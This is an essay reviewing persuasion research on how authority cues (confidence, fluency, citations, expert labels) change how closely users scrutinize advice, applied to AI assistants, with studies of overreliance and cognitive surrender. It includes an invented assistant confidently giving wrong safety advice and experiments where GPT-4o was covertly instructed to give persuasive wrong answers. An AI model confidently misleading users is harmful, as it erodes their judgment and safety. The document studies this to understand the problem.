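# How cues of assistant authority change how closely users scrutinize advice

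## What does it mean to scrutinize a message, or to go by its source?

An authority cue is a feature of advice, or of its source, that suggests competence regardless of how good the arguments are. Examples include a professional title, a confident tone and a citation. Since the 1970s, social psychologists have studied when people rely on such cues instead of thinking about the arguments. The question now also arises with AI assistants, because they write fluently and confidently on almost any subject, including when they are wrong.

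In an invented example, a traveller asks an AI assistant whether she may pack her power bank in her suitcase. The assistant immediately replies, in two clean paragraphs, that she may, provided its capacity is under 100 watt-hours, because the hold keeps the battery away from passengers if it overheats. This is wrong, because power banks belong in the cabin, where the crew can reach a burning battery. She reads the answer and puts the power bank in her suitcase without thinking any more about it.

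She may have considered the reason and mistakenly found it sensible, or she may have accepted the answer without considering the reason because it sounded knowledgeable. Someone who sees only the packed suitcase cannot tell which. The psychology of persuasion is most useful for understanding how carefully people examine advice, which is a separate question from how often they follow it.

### The elaboration likelihood model

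By the 1970s, persuasion researchers had found that an expert source sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it less convincing. Results for most other variables were just as inconsistent. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that researchers could resolve much of the conflict by considering how much the audience was thinking.

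They call this thinking elaboration, or in plainer English scrutiny, meaning how much a person thinks about the merits of the arguments in a message. Besides reading and understanding the message, the person relates each argument to what she already knows and produces thoughts of her own, as the traveller would if she remembered a story about a burning phone and wondered who would notice one among the luggage. Scrutiny ranges from no thought about the arguments to full consideration of every one. In Petty and Cacioppo's example, the Secretary of the Treasury recommends a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own return under the new rules, while another favors the reform because he trusts the Secretary.

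The model's two routes correspond to the ends of the continuum. On the central route, a person changes her mind because she has weighed the arguments, while on the peripheral route she changes it because of a simple cue, with little thought about the arguments.

Peripheral processing, as Petty and Cacioppo use the term, can still involve thought. They compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and works through each option. The other has not studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer and that "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. Similarly, a user who reflects that the assistant has been right about airlines before has thought about the source without examining the argument.

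The central route does not guarantee a correct answer either. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective scrutiny, in which a person follows the arguments wherever they lead, from biased scrutiny, in which something pushes her thoughts toward one side. First-time buyers comparing mortgages and parents deciding whether their children are delinquents may both think at length, but the buyers want the best loan and do not care which bank offers it, while the parents have a large stake in the answer.

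People think carefully about a message only when they have both the motivation and the ability. Motivation comes from personal relevance, responsibility for the outcome, and need for cognition, which is a person's measured tendency to seek and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on knowledge of the topic, a comprehensible message, and freedom from distraction. Someone who doesn't care about an argument mostly won't evaluate it, even if she could. When she cares but lacks the knowledge, she falls back on whatever cues there are. If that is right, raising the stakes will not by itself make people check an assistant's answer on a subject they know nothing about, and may only make them look harder for signs that the assistant is trustworthy.

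Cues therefore have relatively more influence on what people believe when they are less motivated or less able to scrutinize a message. Petty and Cacioppo also expect a change of mind by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better, because the person has connected the conclusion to her other beliefs.

Readers can process the same words by either route. In another of their examples, a cigarette advertisement lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker worried about his health reads them for information about tar, while a teenager who does not smoke may notice only that there are twenty. An expert's name can serve as a cue, but it can also have other effects, such as changing how much people think about the message.

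### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently drew a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). She called the effortful mode systematic and the easier one heuristic, after the rules of thumb that people apply in it. Examples are that experts' statements can usually be believed, that people generally agree with those they like, and that a message is probably wrong if the rest of the audience disapproves. They come from experience and are often good, but people who rely on such rules will accept some conclusions that a careful reading would have led them to reject, and reject some that they should have accepted.

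*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) uses two competing principles to explain when people stop relying on a simple rule and start reading a message closely. People prefer to use as little effort as possible, but they also want a certain degree of confidence in their judgment, called the sufficiency threshold. They try simple rules first and stop if these make them confident enough. Otherwise, they go on to systematic processing until they reach the threshold, so long as they are able.

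Suppose, hypothetically, that the traveller wants to be 80 percent sure, and the rule that assistants get travel questions right makes her 85 percent sure. She has no reason to examine the answer further. If a friend has just told her about a fire on board a plane, she may want to be 95 percent sure, which leaves her ten points short, so she has to think about the reason given in the answer. She would also fall short if the answer contained an admission of doubt and the rule therefore made her only 60 percent sure. Raising the confidence a person wants or lowering the confidence she has can therefore get her to scrutinize an answer more closely, if she is capable of it. An assured tone plausibly raises the confidence she has, and so reduces scrutiny.

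The two models overlap heavily, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, deny that there are two kinds of process at all. The clearest difference between the models is whether both modes can run at once. In Chaiken's model, a cue can keep its full force while the person reads closely, and can even bias how they interpret the message. In the elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo stress a trade-off, describing a continuum along which cues gradually lose influence as scrutiny increases. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that this rival model treats its routes as mutually exclusive, which is a little unfair given that continuum.

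Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested this in 1994 with a fictional telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favorable description, supposedly from the magazine *Consumer Reports* or from a Kmart sales pamphlet, with arguments that were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. People who thought their opinion hardly mattered went by the source regardless of the arguments. Those who thought it mattered followed the arguments when these conflicted with the source, and were influenced by both when the two agreed. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source affected what these careful readers thought about the product, so the same description seemed better when it was attributed to the magazine.

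The ambiguous condition matters a good deal for AI advice because laypeople cannot easily tell whether much of that advice is strong or weak. A user may read such an answer attentively and still be swayed by how authoritative it seems.

### The argument-quality test

Researchers cannot observe scrutiny directly, and the standard way to infer it is the argument-quality test. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) explains the test's logic.

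1. The experimenter writes a pool of arguments for a single position and asks a pretest group to think carefully about them. Arguments that draw mostly favorable thoughts go into the strong message, and arguments that draw mostly objections go into the weak one. Both messages recommend the same thing.
2. New participants receive one message or the other. Before they read it, the experimenter varies whatever is under study, for instance whether the message comes from an expert.
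3. Participants report how far they agree with the recommendation.
4. The experimenter compares agreement after strong arguments with agreement after weak ones. A wide gap means that people scrutinized the message, since only someone who considers the arguments can respond to their quality. A narrow gap suggests that they did not.

The table gives invented average ratings for three groups of readers, with agreement on a scale from 1 to 9.

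| Readers | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, no expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, no expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the arguments | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Go by the source | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Think less when an expert speaks | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

In the first row, strong arguments score four points higher than weak ones and the expert label adds nothing, so readers are scrutinizing the message. In the second, the expert label adds three points and argument quality makes no difference, so readers are relying on the cue. In the third, strong arguments score four points higher than weak ones without an expert (7 − 3), but only one point higher with an expert (7 − 6). The expert label has cut readers' sensitivity to argument quality by three points, which is the pattern to expect if authority cues make people examine advice less closely.

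The expert raised agreement in both the second and third rows, so an experimenter who measured only agreement could not tell readers who never weigh arguments from readers who stop weighing them when an expert appears. Studies of AI advice often have this problem because they measure only whether people followed the advice. The third row's pattern could also arise if readers weighed the arguments carefully but the label biased them to go easy on weak ones. Many experimenters therefore also ask people to list the thoughts they had while reading.

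In work from 1976 that Petty and Briñol describe, distracting people made strong messages less persuasive and weak messages more persuasive. The sensible conclusion is that distraction interferes with both favorable thoughts about good arguments and objections to bad ones. If the experimenters had used only one kind of message, they would have concluded that distraction hurts persuasion, or that it helps.

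The first step of the test has a weakness, because it defines "strong" arguments only as those that people tend to like when they think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a conference paper on these materials, discusses an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If highly motivated participants responded equally to strong and weak arguments, researchers would conclude that the arguments had not really differed in strength, rather than count the result as evidence against the theory. The definition also doesn't require strong arguments to be true. An assistant can therefore support a false answer with arguments that are strong in this sense, and a user who scrutinizes them may come away more convinced.

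A cruder problem is that differences in the message can themselves act as cues. In Chaiken's first experiment, University of Massachusetts undergraduates read an interview in which an administrator praised or insulted students and then gave either six arguments or two for a proposal. Students who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they had reason to like him. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by his likability, and the number of arguments made no difference. The first group could have responded to the number of arguments without scrutinizing them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people learn from experience to treat length as a sign of strength. They cite an experiment in which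 people who seemed to be following such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

### The examination study of 1981

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) designed the experiment in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* to close this gap. They held the number of arguments at eight and varied only their quality.

The participants, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, believed they were rating the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements for a campus radio station. In every recording, the same male speaker proposed that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their major to graduate, an idea that most of the students did not welcome.

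The experiment varied three things. Half the students read that the university was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them, and the other half read that any change was ten years away. Half believed that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and the other half believed that the report came from a class at a local high school. Half heard strong arguments supported by data and statistics, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The rest heard weak arguments that relied on opinion and anecdote, for example that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

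Petty and colleagues combined two measures of attitude into a standardized score, on which higher numbers mean more support for the exam.

| Personal relevance | Arguments | Expert source | High-school source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (next year) | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High (next year) | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low (in ten years) | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low (in ten years) | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

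For students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments added about 1.1 points compared with weak ones, averaged over the two sources, and the expert source added about 0.1. For students the exam could not affect, strong arguments added about 0.3 points and the expert source about 0.7. The change in the effect of the arguments was statistically significant (F = 6.05, p < .02), and the change in the effect of expertise was only just significant (F = 3.92, p < .05).

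The results for individual groups are less certain. At low relevance, the expert was reliably more persuasive than the high-school class only when the arguments were weak, and Petty and colleagues write only that the reverse pattern "tended to occur" at low relevance. A control group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18. Only two groups scored reliably higher, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam they might face. The experiment therefore does not show that the Carnegie report persuaded students whom the exam would not affect. Part of the report's advantage may have come from students rating the proposal lower when it came from schoolchildren.

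Students also rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. They gave the Princeton professor 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7, a small gap given the difference in their credentials. Argument quality had a larger effect on this rating, which was 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. So people also infer competence from what they hear, and users of an assistant may do this a lot, because they often have little besides the answer to go on.

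Recall was a poor measure of scrutiny. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 versus 3.2), but relevance did not affect recall, and how much students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. Similarly, a user who can repeat an assistant's reasons may not have weighed them.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, found a similar pattern using a magazine advertisement endorsed by either a celebrity or an ordinary person, though how well such findings replicate is disputed. The 1981 experiment leaves open whether an expert source itself reduces scrutiny. The date of the exam changed how closely students scrutinized the message, and the expert source had more influence when scrutiny was low. At low relevance, the gap between strong and weak arguments was smaller with the expert (0.15) than with the high-school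 class (0.52), as it would be if expertise discouraged thought. But Petty and colleagues found no significant interaction between expertise and argument quality, and with about 18 students per cell, they would have missed all but a large one.

### Authority cues an AI assistant can give off

Most of the cues in these experiments have a counterpart in an AI assistant's answer, and one answer can combine several of them. An assistant may state a claim without hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", in fluent prose free of slips, and its conversational manner may make it likable. Length and a long list of reasons can work like Chaiken's six arguments. Citations and links suggest research, even to a user who opens none of them, and an explanation or a display of step-by-step reasoning suggests that somebody has already checked the answer. Exact figures and technical vocabulary may do the same. Speed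 may also be a cue. Chaiken cites a 1976 finding that fast talkers seemed more credible and persuaded more, and an assistant replies in seconds. Labels are another kind of cue, such as a well-known company's name or a persona introduced as a doctor or a tax adviser. The plainest label, "AI", can call up a machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are objective and accurate or, in its negative form, that they lack intuition and feeling.

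## Do people think less, or more, when the source is an expert?

In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a source can affect people in several ways, depending mostly on how much they would be thinking anyway. The model therefore makes no general prediction that these cues reduce scrutiny, even though a reader who trusts an expert can leave the thinking to the expert.

### What an expert can do to a reader

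When people think little about a message, they can be persuaded simply because its source is an expert, as the students whom the exam could not affect seem to have been in 1981. *Central and Peripheral Routes* likens this to accepting a proposal because somebody made it over a pleasant lunch. *Persuasive communication of risk information* reports a similar effect outside the laboratory, among 178 people aged 19 to 66 who considered the risks of large-scale coal use. Highly credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones among people who scored low on involvement and need for cognition, but credibility made no difference among high scorers. The researchers sorted people by questionnaire, though, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

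An expert source can instead make people think more when they are undecided about whether a message deserves their attention. In 1983 Martin Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo tested students for field dependence, a measure of how hard someone finds it to pick out a simple shape hidden in a complicated figure. Students who found the shapes easily responded to argument quality whoever the source was. Those who struggled responded to it more when the source was credible, presumably because an expert's message seemed more worth the effort.

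When people are already reading carefully, an expert source can hardly make them read more closely, but it can still affect how they judge the arguments. The main evidence is the condition with ambiguous arguments in Chaiken and Maheswaran's answering-machine experiment, reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994).

In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), a preliminary experiment, college-aged participants in a happy or sad mood read a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad readers more than the happy ones and biased the sad readers' thoughts about the message. Sad people often process messages more carefully, so this fits the idea that careful readers use the source to interpret unclear arguments.

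Gerd Bohner, Markus Ruder and Hans-Peter Erb argued in 2002 that readers expect more from an expert, so they may judge clearly weak arguments more harshly than if a layperson had made them.

It also matters when people learn about the source. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes an experiment in which Pablo Briñol and Petty had participants nod or shake their heads while listening to arguments about campus ID cards, supposedly to test headphones. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less persuasive. Briñol and Petty concluded that nodding made people surer of whatever they were thinking, including their objections. Zakary Tormala, Briñol and Petty found in 2006 that a credible source can also make people surer of their thoughts if they learn who wrote the message after thinking about it. By that logic, a user who finds fault with an answer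 and then sees that it came from a specialist medical system could become more confident in her objection.

### Trust and surprise

An expert may still have reasons to mislead. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, proposed that people who would rather avoid mental effort (those low in need for cognition) skip it when they can assume the speaker is truthful. In a preliminary study, honesty was the trait people most associated with a source of accurate information. In the main experiments, participants low in need for cognition scrutinized a message more when they had reason to doubt the source's honesty, while those high in need for cognition scrutinized it either way.

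This looks like the reverse of Heesacker's result, in which credibility encouraged scrutiny. The two results may be compatible if expertise makes a message seem worth reading, while honesty makes it seem unnecessary to check. This explanation is plausible but post hoc, and an AI assistant's manner could easily suggest both expertise and honesty. Users may also have few suspicions about an assistant's motives and still doubt its accuracy. Since honesty seems to matter here because it suggests accuracy, doubts about accuracy should affect scrutiny in a similar way to doubts about honesty.

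Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, argue that taking an unexpected position reduces scrutiny only when the position goes against the speaker's own interest. Earlier researchers had found that unexpected positions reduce scrutiny because they make the speaker seem more trustworthy. But a position against the interest of the speaker's group surprised people and made them scrutinize the message more. If users see the shop's interests as the chatbot's own, they might therefore scrutinize a shop's chatbot less when it recommends a rival's cheaper product than when it recommends the shop's.

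*Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports that people also scrutinized a message more when its source had an unexpected combination of traits. Its two experiments combined expertise with likability and then with honesty. Maheswaran and Chaiken found something similar when the message conflicted with what readers had been led to expect. Participants who thought the task was unimportant read carefully only when there was such a conflict, while those who thought it was important read carefully regardless.

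In 2010 Uma Karmarkar and Tormala applied this idea to confidence. In three experiments, one of them using a restaurant recommendation, non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, and experts when they sounded uncertain. The researchers proposed that people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be tentative, and become more involved in a message that violates this expectation. Closer attention should help only a speaker with good arguments, so an expert with bad ones would gain nothing by sounding unsure.

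Løhre and colleagues repeated the restaurant experiment in 2024 with 1,018 participants. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failed replication. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), which is the opposite of what the original theory predicts. For non-experts, the advantage of sounding certain was 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In an extended analysis that controlled for the reason the source gave for being sure or unsure, certainty increased persuasiveness by 0.25 standard deviations overall. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the confident recommendation would be more persuaded than a random reader of the unsure one about 57 percent of the time.

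I would therefore put little weight on the claim that experts gain influence by hedging. The replication is weaker evidence about scrutiny, since a confident recommendation could persuade readers more whether they thought about it less or just as much.

### What these results predict for an assistant

Most of these experiments varied who the source was, but an assistant's authority often comes from its tone. *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2024) treats a speaker's confidence as a characteristic of the source, like expertise. If this also holds for written answers, and a confident tone makes an assistant seem more expert and trustworthy, the experiments' findings lead to the following predictions.

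| Finding | Assistant sounds sure | Assistant sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise is a cue when people think little (Petty and colleagues) | User agrees more, whatever the reasons | User agrees less, whatever the reasons |
| Expertise makes a message seem worth reading (Heesacker) | An undecided user reads more closely | An undecided user reads less closely |
| Expertise colors ambiguous arguments (Chaiken and Maheswaran) | A careful user finds unclear reasons stronger | A careful user finds unclear reasons weaker |
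| Trusted sources get less scrutiny (Priester and Petty) | A user who avoids effort checks less | A user who avoids effort checks more |
| Mismatches draw attention (Karmarkar and Tormala) | User checks more if she thought it no expert | User checks more if she thought it an expert |

The second and fourth rows contradict each other for a user who is only moderately interested. The last two give the same prediction when the user regards the assistant as an expert, since its hesitation should increase scrutiny both by creating doubt and by causing surprise. Their predictions differ when she already thinks poorly of the assistant, because its hesitation would give her another reason for doubt but would not surprise her. If surprise causes the added scrutiny, hedging should also lose its effect once assistants hedge routinely.

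### Is a cue just another piece of evidence?

All of these predictions assume a meaningful distinction between relying on a source and weighing arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson reject that distinction. In their unimodel, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion by if-then rules. A student may believe that if an expert recommends an exam, it is good, and conclude that this exam is good because an expert recommends it. Or she may believe that if an exam raises test scores, it is good, and conclude that this exam is good because it raises them. Both inferences have the same form, but the evidence can vary in its relevance and in how much effort it takes to process.

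Kruglanski and Thompson object that the earlier experiments usually paired long, complex arguments with short, simple cues. In the 1981 study, for instance, students got a brief attribution and eight arguments. Those who cared little might have relied on the attribution because it was easy to process, rather than because it concerned the source. Kruglanski and Thompson made the source information harder to process, for example by giving an expert's credentials at length. According to Simply Psychology, this information influenced only people who were thinking hard, which is the pattern expected of arguments. The difference between cues and arguments also tended to disappear when the two were equally relevant.

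Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer replied in the same year that the elaboration likelihood model distinguishes ways of using information and does not assign each kind of information to a single route. A tired patient may rely on a doctor's title, but may examine the doctor's credentials in detail when preparing for major surgery. In their view, a long résumé that influences only careful readers is consistent with the model, because those readers are treating it as evidence.

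I think the reply saves the model, but the criticism of the experiments stands. An experiment that compares a one-line label with several paragraphs of argument cannot show whether people prefer sources or just prefer short messages. This matters for AI advice because an assistant's reasons are often short too. In the power-bank example, the reason about the hold takes one clause. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, even an uninterested traveller could respond to the quality of such a reason, and making reasons simpler might help more than removing signs of authority. Detailed statistics on the assistant's past accuracy would mainly influence users willing to work through them.

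The reply also makes the model harder to test, because almost any effect of an expert fits one of the model's roles. Simply Psychology makes the fair criticism that researchers can choose among these roles after seeing the data, and usually infer scrutiny from the results they want to explain.

The criticism is weaker at the extremes, where an experimenter can make a topic highly relevant, or distract people heavily, and predict in advance whether arguments or cues will matter more. It is stronger in the middle because nobody has specified how much thought counts as moderate. Many people who ask an assistant for advice are probably in the middle, since they care about the answer and know a little about the subject.

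### Do the findings replicate?

The broadest evidence for the model is Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled 134 effects from experiments comparing strong and weak arguments. As Simply Psychology reports, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people processed the message centrally, as the model predicts. The advantage was smaller in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Ratings of how strongly each experiment manipulated its conditions did not reliably predict the size of the effect, even though a stronger push toward careful reading should produce a clearer difference. A meta-analysis can also overstate an effect if researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

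Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which many laboratories repeated a set of psychology experiments, did not have that problem. It included an experiment from a 1983 paper by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, who had found that people high in need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* classes the replication as mixed. Overall, the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, although argument quality accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in responses (ηp² = 0.033). The project had set out to reproduce the influence of need for cognition on this effect, but found no reliable influence.

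Petty and Cacioppo responded by listing possible limitations of the replication. In 2017, Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of them by running a revised procedure alongside the Many Labs version. The original pattern appeared only with the revised procedure. This was a better response than simply arguing that the replicators had done it wrong, because others could check the claim.

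Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, at nine sites with 1,219 participants. With the revised procedure, people high in need for cognition again responded more to argument quality (p < .001). The effect was f² = 0.025, or about 2.5 units of variation explained for every 100 unexplained, which was much smaller than Luttrell's team had estimated. Ebersole and colleagues did not find that the revised procedure worked reliably better than the Many Labs one (p = .135). Luttrell's estimates for both effects fell outside the new 95 percent confidence intervals.

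The link between need for cognition and scrutiny seems to be real, but it is small, and nobody has shown that flaws in the procedure caused the earlier failure to find it. Ebersole and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the revised procedure and large samples in future work.

For AI advice, I would rely on the framework's basic distinction and its method of comparing strong and weak arguments. I also expect users who are more motivated and able to think to respond more to the quality of an assistant's reasons, though perhaps only slightly. However, the 2016 and 2017 replications tested differences between people, not whether an expert source makes the same person think less. The evidence on that question comes from a handful of older experiments with conflicting results.

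Small effects also require larger experiments. By a rough calculation, an experiment needs about 315 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one Ebersole and colleagues found, more than twice as many as took part in the 1981 exam study. If the true effect is at the bottom of their confidence interval (f² = 0.006), the number rises to about 1,300. A smaller experiment may find no change in scrutiny when an assistant sounds more confident, even if there is one.

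## How closely do people check an assistant's advice?

Few experiments on AI advice use the argument-quality test. Most record whether people took the advice, which is easier to measure and often matters more in practice. A doctor's wrong decision can harm the patient no matter how long the doctor thought about it. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both terms describe outcomes, not how carefully people examined the advice.

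### What the measures can show

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead about scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Following right and wrong advice | Reliance, and how well people tell good advice from bad | People may know the answer already, or find a wrong argument convincing |
| Change from a first answer | How far the advice moved someone | A big change can follow careful thought or none |
| Reading time | Time spent on the text | A slow reader may be confused or distracted |
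| Clicks on sources, as in Kim and colleagues (2025) | An attempt to check | People can open a source without reading it, or check an answer from memory |
| Response to argument quality | Sensitivity to the merits of the reasons | A terrible reason can also act as a cue that the adviser is incompetent |

Whether someone follows a wrong answer does not show whether they examined the reason for it. Even a person who rejects the answer may not have examined the reason, since some people never take advice from a machine.

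Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice gives some evidence of how closely they check it. Someone who accepts everything follows both equally often, so a gap between the two rates shows that people are using some judgment. But they may be accepting advice only when it agrees with what they already knew. The lack of a gap doesn't prove that people are careless, because careful readers will also accept right and wrong answers equally often if the arguments for both look equally good.

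Surveys of people's intention to adopt AI advice, such as Chen, Yin and Gong's, are even less direct evidence of how closely people check it. They can show that people who find an assistant credible also intend to use it. But people may find it credible because they weighed its arguments and liked them, just as the students in the 1981 exam study came to see the writer of the strong arguments as credible. An intention to take advice in general also doesn't show how anyone read a particular answer.

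Online comments seem more promising as evidence because people write them in response to a real message. *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* (2025) examined 11,942 comments on fake stories that circulated on Chinese platforms, including one about the collapse of a cliffside monastery. Two coders assigned 90.5 percent to the peripheral route and 9.5 percent to the central route. About three quarters of the peripheral comments expressed emotion. The paper concludes that realistic AI content discourages deeper thought.

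The comments cannot support that conclusion. Many came from people who already knew the story was fake, such as those demanding punishment for its makers, so the rumor had not persuaded them by either route. A person can also examine a video closely, decide it is fake and then post only an insult. The coding is debatable too. Coders counted a complaint that the penalty for spreading rumors is too light as deep thinking, but a call for severe punishment to prevent more fake news as emotional expression. Their high agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.89) shows only that they applied the scheme consistently. The study also had no comparison group of rumors made by people, so it cannot show whether AI contributed to the result.

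### Following an assistant into error

Experiments that control what the assistant says give better evidence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions,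 chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short reason for each answer and presented the wrong ones confidently.

People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without an assistant got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Including the questions on which they didn't consult it, people with an assistant got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent right when its answer was wrong.

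The 79.8 percent figure overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people chose to consult the assistant on 52.8 percent of the questions where its advice was wrong. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as the unaided group, the assistant on balance turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 such consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still a large effect.

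The assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who received a larger share of wrong answers. This is less surprising given that they had no feedback, but it means they could not have relied on how certain they felt to notice the errors.

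It is harder to say whether these people examined the advice, because the wrong answers feel right and the assistant gave a reason for each. When participants consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time across the three experiments, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. Participants corrected the answer 19.7 percent of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as cognitive offloading, meaning using a tool while continuing to think for oneself. In the remaining 7.1 percent of cases, they rejected the wrong answer and gave another wrong one. This scoring counts a participant as surrendering even if she studied the assistant's reason for a minute and found it convincing. The experiments therefore establish overreliance, and minimal scrutiny is only a plausible explanation for it.

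### Hurry, money and feedback

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per question. The limit reduced accuracy by about 14 points when they worked alone and by 13 points when they had the assistant. Hurried participants followed wrong advice about as often as the others (72.3 versus 74.6 percent) but followed right advice less often (67.4 versus 80.3 percent), perhaps partly because some ran out of time. Time pressure may also have made people slightly more credulous. In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, it increased surrender relative to offloading, but the effect was barely statistically significant (p = .044).

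In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a $20 lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 versus 87.6 percent). This is better evidence of scrutiny than anything in the first experiment, because people who had merely become suspicious would have rejected more of the right answers too.

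| Accuracy in the third experiment | Control | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant had the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant had the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback improved accuracy in every row, including the one without an assistant. In the control group, accuracy was 11.7 points lower with a wrong assistant than without one. In the group with money and feedback, it was 18.7 points lower. Each participant answered only one question unaided, so the difference between those two gaps could easily be noise. But nothing here suggests that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, relative to what the same people could have done alone. Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so the experiment cannot show which one helped.

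None of the three experiments varied how authoritative the assistant seemed. Shaw and Nave list its perceived authority, its fluency and the format of its answers as likely influences on surrender, and they hypothesize that users treat fluent, confident output as authoritative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike AI, also notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender. Many people might have made the same errors even if the assistant had sounded hesitant.

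### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) observe in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that those experiments gave participants no measured way to decline to answer. People who realize they cannot judge an answer can still decline to give one, which is a sensible response to an adviser they cannot check. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline, in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

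All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer wrongly. Participants with access to AI could ask for its answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last one. Some participants in the last three experiments gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

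| Share of "I don't know" answers | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (live answers on request) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (recorded answers on request) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (with confidence ratings) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 (with reminders of the stakes) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 (answers shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

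Without stakes, people with AI answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, while people without it answered 27.5 percent correctly. Some people with AI must therefore have given its wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly on their own. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

In Study 3, among people with money at stake, those with AI answered about 92 percent of the questions and got 16 percent right, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents.

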